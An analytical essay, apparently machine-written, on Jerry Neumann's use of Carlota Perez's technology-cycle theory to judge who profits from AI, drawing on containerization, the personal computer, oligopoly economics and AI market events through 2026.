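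Corporate venture funds did not fade away either. A reader from the trade publication Global Corporate Venturing had predicted more accurately in 2015 that they would matter more for a long time. Corporate investors took part in a record amount of venture funding in 2021, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google later invested billions of dollars in AI startups.

The largest companies give the theory more support. Six of the ten most valuable American companies at the end of 2015 were still in the top ten at the end of 2025: Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Berkshire Hathaway. Newcomers to the list, such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla, were in business well before 2015. Still, there was more change than in the 1950s, when there was almost none. Nvidia, worth less than $20 billion in 2015, became the most valuable company in the world.

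Neumann also offered a more precise test, saying he would agree that Perez was wrong if more than one startup in the "internet of things", meaning everyday equipment connected to the internet, became a major company within ten years. Samsara, which sells sensors and cameras for truck fleets, probably counts as one, and it is hard to name a second of similar size. In the same reply he wrote that AI assistants "might make life slightly more efficient" but would not change the wider economy. That prediction has held up much less well.

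Neumann's forecast that computing would become invisible largely came true, since few people now think of a taxi app as an internet company. But he said in 2025 that the predictions had seemed silly to him when he made them, because they were so obviously going to happen. A forecast that almost anyone would have made in 2015 is weak evidence that Perez is right.

### Where the cycle stands

The theory could still be right if Neumann got the date wrong, and Perez would agree that he did. Her 2015 chart places that year at the turning point between installation and deployment. In 2019 she compared the current period to the 1930s, and Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) quotes her as saying that the ICT revolution seemed "stuck" in installation or at the turning point. In her view a golden age depends on government policy as well as technology, and governments had not yet done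 enough.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2021 that deployment was nearly over. He placed the turning point at the dot-com crash. Over the next two decades, billions of people came online and established companies such as Apple and Microsoft produced some of the best returns. By 2021, new products were saturating their markets within a few years and big companies had more profits than places to invest them, which matched Perez's description of maturity. Thompson thought cryptocurrency might be the next revolution, but said he wasn't sure of any of this.

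Neumann still disagreed with Perez in 2025. He cited the growth in ordinary Americans' pay and wealth between 2010 and 2019 as evidence of a golden age, and said that such ages are hard to recognize while they are happening. That may be true, but the theory is not much use for planning if its author and two careful readers can disagree about whether the same years came before deployment, during it or near its end.

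Past deployment periods vary too much in length to show when the next revolution was due. They lasted 32, 25, 13 and 28 years, measured from the end of each recession to the next big bang and using the American date for the Depression. If the ICT wave's recession ended in 2003, the next revolution could have been due between 2016 and 2035. If the recession that began in 2008 belongs to the same turning point, as Perez thinks, those dates would be later.

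Some of Neumann's readers divided the waves differently. One argued that the counterpart of the Model T was the iPhone of 2007, so installation was still under way. Broadband had attracted about $100 billion in the 1990s, while forecasters expected mobile companies to spend $1.4 trillion on 4G networks in five years. Neumann answered that the 1990s cables were a gamble, whereas the 4G networks were a planned, low-risk investment. This is a fair reply about the networks, but it doesn't explain why a product as important as the smartphone should count as just a continuation of the same wave.

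Others saw several waves running at once. Cantrill counted separate booms and busts in personal computers, software, the internet and mobile phones. Neumann compared them to the successive manufacturing techniques behind Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Each technique reached its limits, but the overall curve kept rising. He also argued that there can be only one revolution at a time, because each absorbs so much money and talent. Perez is less strict, and her chart shows the steel and automobile waves overlapping by more than a decade. Mathews (2012) treats the growth of renewable energy as a secondary surge within the ICT wave.

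Another reader thought innovation was speeding up, so long quiet periods were over. Neumann asked why, in that case, the cycles had not become shorter. The gaps between big bangs shrank from 58 years to 46 and then 33, but the next was 63.

### The case for long waves

The idea that capitalism moves in long waves is much older than Perez's book. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described upswings and downswings that together lasted about fifty years, and Joseph Schumpeter later linked them to clusters of inventions. Chris Freeman and Francisco Louçã defended the idea in *As Time Goes By* (2001), which Neumann recommended as "tighter, better argued" than Perez's book. They doubted that growth statistics alone could reveal the waves, and proposed "reasoned history", a method of studying technology, politics and institutions together. They also looked for patterns in areas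 such as strikes and unusually high profits. In their account a technology's whole life, from its scientific origins to its last remaining uses, can take more than a century.

Perez worked with Freeman but gave up the term "long waves". Schumpeter's dates put the 1920s in a downswing, although the American economy was booming and the technologies behind the postwar boom were already spreading. She tracked how far a technology had spread through the economy instead of how fast the economy was growing, and called this spread a "great surge". This accounts for the 1920s boom, but she acknowledges that a great surge is a historical narrative with "inevitably fuzzy" dates, whereas researchers can test long waves against growth figures.

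The best argument for the theory is that it explains why the pattern should repeat. Old technologies run out of profitable improvements, and investors with idle money look for new technologies and put too much into them at once. Each step is plausible, and historians can check it against the records of a particular boom. The theory's weakness is that there have been only four complete cycles, and Perez knew all four when she built it. Neumann conceded that the historical evidence is convincing partly because "that evidence is what the theory was built to explain". By 2025 he was calling the theory a description of a process, not science.

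## Who will capture the value that AI creates

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Neumann asked whether AI could make itself more intelligent than people. He thought current AI could not. Two years later he used Perez's cycle to work out who would profit from AI.

### The 2023 forecast

In Reaction Wheel's *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* (2023), Neumann divided the history of AI by the kind of reasoning that programs used. Early programs used deduction, which applies known rules to known facts, as in playing checkers. Later programs used induction, which finds the rules in data. Firefly, a 1990s website, recommended music based on which bands the same people liked. Neumann saw generative AI as induction on a far larger scale. People can also think up an explanation for what they observe and build something new from it, which he called invention.

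Neumann argued that a program cannot move from one kind of reasoning to the next by itself. A deductive proof of the rules of deduction would have to assume those rules, and justifying induction by its past successes already relies on induction. Deductive AI never turned itself into inductive AI, so he expected inductive AI would never arrive at invention. He expected it to make small improvements to itself and then level off, and he saw signs that this had already begun.

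This argument confuses justifying a method with discovering it. A child learns from experience without first answering philosophers' objections, and a program may learn to form explanations without being able to prove that explaining works. The forecast has also failed. Neumann cited the mathematician Geordie Williamson, who considered mathematics a litmus test for machine learning, and AI models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In 2025 Neumann still wrote that generative AI was in an "evolutionary stage", but progress has since made that remark outdated too.

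In the 2023 post, Neumann also dismissed the fear that AI might destroy humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Neumann replied that general intelligence requires the ability to discard goals, so such a machine would not be generally intelligent. But a machine that can discard its goals might adopt others that are just as bad for people. Neumann conceded in a footnote that someone could build a system much like Bostrom's. He regarded that as misuse, and no more a reason to fear AI research than the atomic bomb was a reason to fear nuclear physics.

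Neumann's remarks on regulation concern technology companies in general. On Oxide and Friends he called the rules that followed the dot-com crash "tepid" and said nobody in the United States could complain about regulation.

### Computers and containers

In "AI Will Not Make You Rich", which Colossus published in September 2025, Neumann accepted that AI would create a lot of value and asked who would keep it. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI.

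Neumann's argument starts from his theory that uncertainty works as a moat because surprised competitors react slowly. AI surprised nobody, he wrote, because it extends the computer industry's long effort to build a thinking machine. The large technology companies therefore competed from the start. Only a few companies can afford to build the biggest models, and those companies control how outsiders may use them, which limits the experiments that could produce something unexpected. He predicts that competition will end in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, and that most of the gains will go to customers.

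Neumann's example of a surprise was the personal computer. Intel's 8080 processor had a list price of $360, but around 1975 MOS Technology began selling its 6502 for $25, which Steve Wozniak could afford for a prototype Apple. Few people other than hobbyists cared. *The New York Times* mentioned personal computers four times in 1976, and IBM's and DEC's customers were not asking for them. IBM did not launch its own until August 1981. By then Apple had raised $100 million on the stock market, and he thought Apple would not have survived if IBM had entered the market in 1979.

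Everyone could see the benefits of containerization. In 1956 Malcom McLean, whose company became SeaLand, launched the first container ship, the *Ideal-X*. Moving a sealed box from truck to ship saved the cost of unpacking and repacking cargo, and ships spent less time idle in port. But people doubted whether dockworkers, ports, railroads and regulators would allow it. McLean got around these obstacles by refitting war-surplus ships, working the dying coastal trade and basing himself in Newark instead of Manhattan.

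Malcom McLean had little chance to build a moat in container shipping. The US Maritime Administration began standardizing containers in 1958, so he could not own the standard. When the idea started to look workable, around 1965, every large shipping line entered the business. Containers still carried less than 1 percent of trade in 1968, but the lines were already adding ships much faster than cargo was growing. They and others spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, or $80 billion in 2025 dollars. This led to a rate war, then mergers and cartels.

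McLean sold SeaLand to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. Daniel Ludwig, a shipping magnate, had bought a million shares of McLean's company for $8.5 million in 1965, and sold them for $50 million in 1969. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase. McLean later bought another shipping line and drove it into bankruptcy by 1986.

The cost of sea freight began to fall dramatically around 1980, and the largest gains went to companies that used it to move their goods. IKEA's flat-packed furniture fitted well into containers, and the company grew from a provincial Scandinavian business in 1972 into the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008. More predictable deliveries let Walmart hold less stock. Sears and Woolworth declined despite cheaper shipping. Furniture makers in North Carolina imported cheap pieces from China to compete with IKEA, and their Chinese suppliers eventually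 replaced them.

Neumann wrote that it is hard to find anyone besides McLean and Ludwig who got rich from containerization itself, but there are at least two others. Chang Yung-fa founded Evergreen in 1968, and Gianluigi Aponte founded MSC, now the largest container line in the world, in 1970. Each started with a secondhand ship after the rush of 1965 and became a billionaire over decades. That would have been too slow for a venture fund that needs to sell within about ten years, so the container story is a better warning to investors than to founders.

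### The forecast for each group

Neumann advised anyone who did not already own part of a model company not to invest in one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a few other early movers might make fortunes, as McLean and Ludwig did. But models would cost so much to build that only a few model companies would remain, and the largest technology companies would fund and own them.

He expected investments in application companies to lose money overall. If an application becomes very valuable, the company that supplies its model can charge more or launch a competing product. Some application companies will find a buyer because they have loyal customers or a very good team. Companies that stand between the models and their users, for example by protecting a client's data, will probably stay mid-sized.

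Neumann thought suppliers had only slightly better prospects. He wrote that general data is a commodity, but that specific, timely data that is hard to reproduce will sell well, as Bloomberg's does. He expected chipmakers to receive much of the money that AI companies spend, but their share prices already assume this. Shipbuilders profited from container shipping from 1965 until demand collapsed after about 1973. Nvidia could be hurt by a similar collapse, because its long-term commitments to suppliers would prevent it from cutting costs quickly if orders fell.

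Neumann preferred businesses that use AI in professional services, healthcare, education, finance and creative work. Together these sectors make up between a third and a half of the world economy. He favored companies that already compete on low prices and high volume. As he also argued on Bloomberg's Odd Lots, companies should use the savings from AI to expand, not just to widen their profit margins. Few of them will need venture capital. Costco, for example, raised only one private round, in 1983, before it went public in 1985.

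He expected AI to make even these businesses grow only modestly faster. The forecasts he used had AI adding between 1 and 7 percent to world output over ten years. If all of the 7 percent fell in a third of the economy, AI would add 21 percent to output there, or about 2 percent a year. With the 1 percent forecast, it would add about 0.3 percent a year.

Those forecasts date from 2023 and 2024 and may be too low. Doubling the higher one to 14 percent would give about 3.6 percent a year. Growth in output is also a poor guide to profits. Suppose a law firm earns $10 million on fees of $100 million, and AI cuts its costs from $90 million to $80 million. If it keeps its fees the same, its profit doubles. It can keep them the same only if no rival passes the savings on to clients, so the case against large profits depends on competition, not on the 2 percent.

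Neumann thought competition in these fields would be stiff, so consumers would gain the most. Factories have already made goods cheaper for consumers. American households spent 55 percent of their budgets on food and clothing in 1918 and 16 percent in 2023. Over the same period, healthcare and education became more expensive because their wages had to keep up with factory wages while their productivity barely rose. AI could make medical advice or tutoring cheap, and services that need a person in the room could take a growing share of spending.

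On Oxide and Friends, in the week the essay appeared, Neumann said instead that the value would go to doctors, lawyers and educators. The two answers are consistent only if professionals keep some of the savings before competition lowers their fees. Many consumers are also knowledge workers. Neumann had argued in 2023 that machines could not leave everyone without an income, because nobody could then buy what the machines produced. That argument may rule out the most extreme case, but a lawyer whose fees fall by half could still lose more as a worker than he gains as a consumer.

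### AI's place in the cycle

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, also placed AI within the ICT revolution. She distinguished a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution, which needs a group of connected technologies. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. But she compared AI with plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production, whereas Neumann compared it with shipping containers, which arrived near the end of that age. She thought AI, together with biotechnology and new materials, might help prepare a sixth revolution.

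Perez still thinks ICT can bring a golden age, as she told Lebdioui in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), but she expects trouble first. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

Perez's other examples create a problem for Neumann. She describes Bessemer steel and electricity as technologies that appeared partway through a revolution and did not start one by themselves. Neumann's essay opens by listing both among technologies that made fortunes, so a technology can make its builders rich even if it belongs to an existing wave. Neumann could reply that steel and electricity arrived while their waves still had room to grow, and that AI has arrived too late. His forecast would then depend on his dating of the ICT wave, which Perez disputes.

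Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, thought AI was starting a new revolution and was already in its frenzy. Neumann disagreed. He said an investor who puts $100 million into an AI company is paying to take part in something that looks inevitable, not betting on an unknown. He also argued that a new revolution would look like the 1970s, with enthusiasts in garages and everyone else indifferent. Cantrill answered that AI had already been through such a period. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and two years later Cantrill did not believe an AI researcher who told him that language was a solved problem.

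AI did surprise people for a while, and OpenAI used those years to build a brand. Even Neumann, who had followed technology for decades, thought in 2023 that generative AI was close to its limits, which suggests that its progress was not easy to foresee. His premise is stronger if restated as a claim that the surprise was short. Google had invented the transformer and already had the money and computers to compete, whereas IBM needed years to take the personal computer seriously.

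Neumann said he would change his mind if anyone could build and train a language model on a laptop and use it without permission. AI might then start a new wave. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and modify, partly meet this condition. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. People can run smaller ones on a laptop and adapt them, but training a leading model still requires a data center.

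That last requirement may be too strict. Wozniak bought his 6502 processor from a company with a chip factory rather than making it himself. Adam Leventhal, the podcast's other host, similarly suggested that today's spending on training might correspond to the expensive development of early chips, with the hobbyists still to come. Neumann replied that OpenAI was planning to spend more than $100 billion, so AI had clearly not become cheap. But total spending can rise while each use gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If open models are the equivalent of the $25 processor, the remaining question is whether people will find uses for them that no large company expected.

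### Models against applications

In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, the blogger Philipp Dubach agrees that companies that only build models will struggle, but he expects applications to capture more value than models. Several companies offer models of similar quality, and a lead lasts only months. Even if they all built artificial general intelligence, they would have to compete on price. An application company with loyal customers could switch to the cheapest model. Dubach compares models to databases, where Oracle won through its sales force and support contracts rather than by having the best database. He thinks Microsoft and Google may still do well by bundling AI with their cloud services and office software.

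Dubach's argument points to a tension in Neumann's. If models are so alike that their makers earn little, a model company cannot raise its prices to take an application's profits, because the application's maker will switch to another model. It can still build or buy a rival product. Neumann named the coding tool Cursor as a likely part of the industry's consolidation. SpaceX, which has owned the model company xAI since February 2026, bought Cursor, and DevOps.com reported in December that SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The purchase supports Neumann's forecast that model and application companies would merge into one kind of business, but it does not show that investors in applications as a group will lose money.

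An oligopoly also need not leave the gains to customers. In a standard economic model named after Antoine Cournot, n identical companies each decide how much to sell, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. The share of the price that is left after the cost of serving one more customer is

(P − c)/P = 1/(nε),

where P is the price, c is that cost, and ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1 percent. If ε is 2, a monopolist keeps half the price and each of four companies keeps an eighth. They must still pay for training their models out of that eighth. If companies with identical products and spare capacity undercut one another instead, two are enough to drive the price down to c.

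AI falls between these cases. Customers pay more for a better model, and computing capacity is scarce, so sellers can charge more than the model costs to run. But Epoch AI's estimate suggests that much cheaper models will match a model that is excellent today within a year. A model company can make good profits as long as it stays ahead, but to do so it has to pay for the next model before it has earned much from the last.

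### The market since September 2025

Investors who followed Neumann's advice to stay out of model companies have so far missed large gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, the month his essay appeared. It raised more at $965 billion in May 2026 and went public at $83 a share in November, according to Anthropic (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) repeated the BBC's description of Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to offer its shares publicly. Even after dilution, someone who invested in September 2025 had several times their money on paper at the offering price.

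Almost all of that gain was still on paper. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, worth about $2 billion, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement. Neumann had written that the people who make money will be those who get out early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that the valuation was also below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI had reduced its own target to $1.25 trillion.

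A steep rise fits the container story, in which Ludwig made almost six times his money as the rate war approached. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November could end up in the position of R.J. Reynolds. But this defense makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can then explain a boom as easily as a crash. A fair test would be whether model companies earn more than their cost of capital over the next several years, after paying for training.

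In most booms, investors build too much before customers arrive, but AI sales have already been strong. In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson lost confidence that AI was a bubble because revenue was surging along with spending. He cited the payments company Stripe, which has said that AI companies are growing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it has seen. But higher revenue doesn't guarantee profit, and container lines lost money even as they carried more and more cargo.

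The Spectator Australia cited a Reuters count of up to $7 trillion in announced plans for chips and data centers, and a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies would sell $570 billion of bonds in 2026. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, predicted that the data center bubble would burst because building ever-larger models must fail. The models' progress has undermined that reason. But companies can overinvest even in a technology that works, as shipping lines did when they bought too many ships, although containers worked as well as anyone had hoped.

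Chip stocks have behaved more as Neumann warned. The PHLX index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending and what they would earn on it. However, a collapse in orders ruined the shipbuilders' boom, whereas the largest technology companies were still planning to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025.
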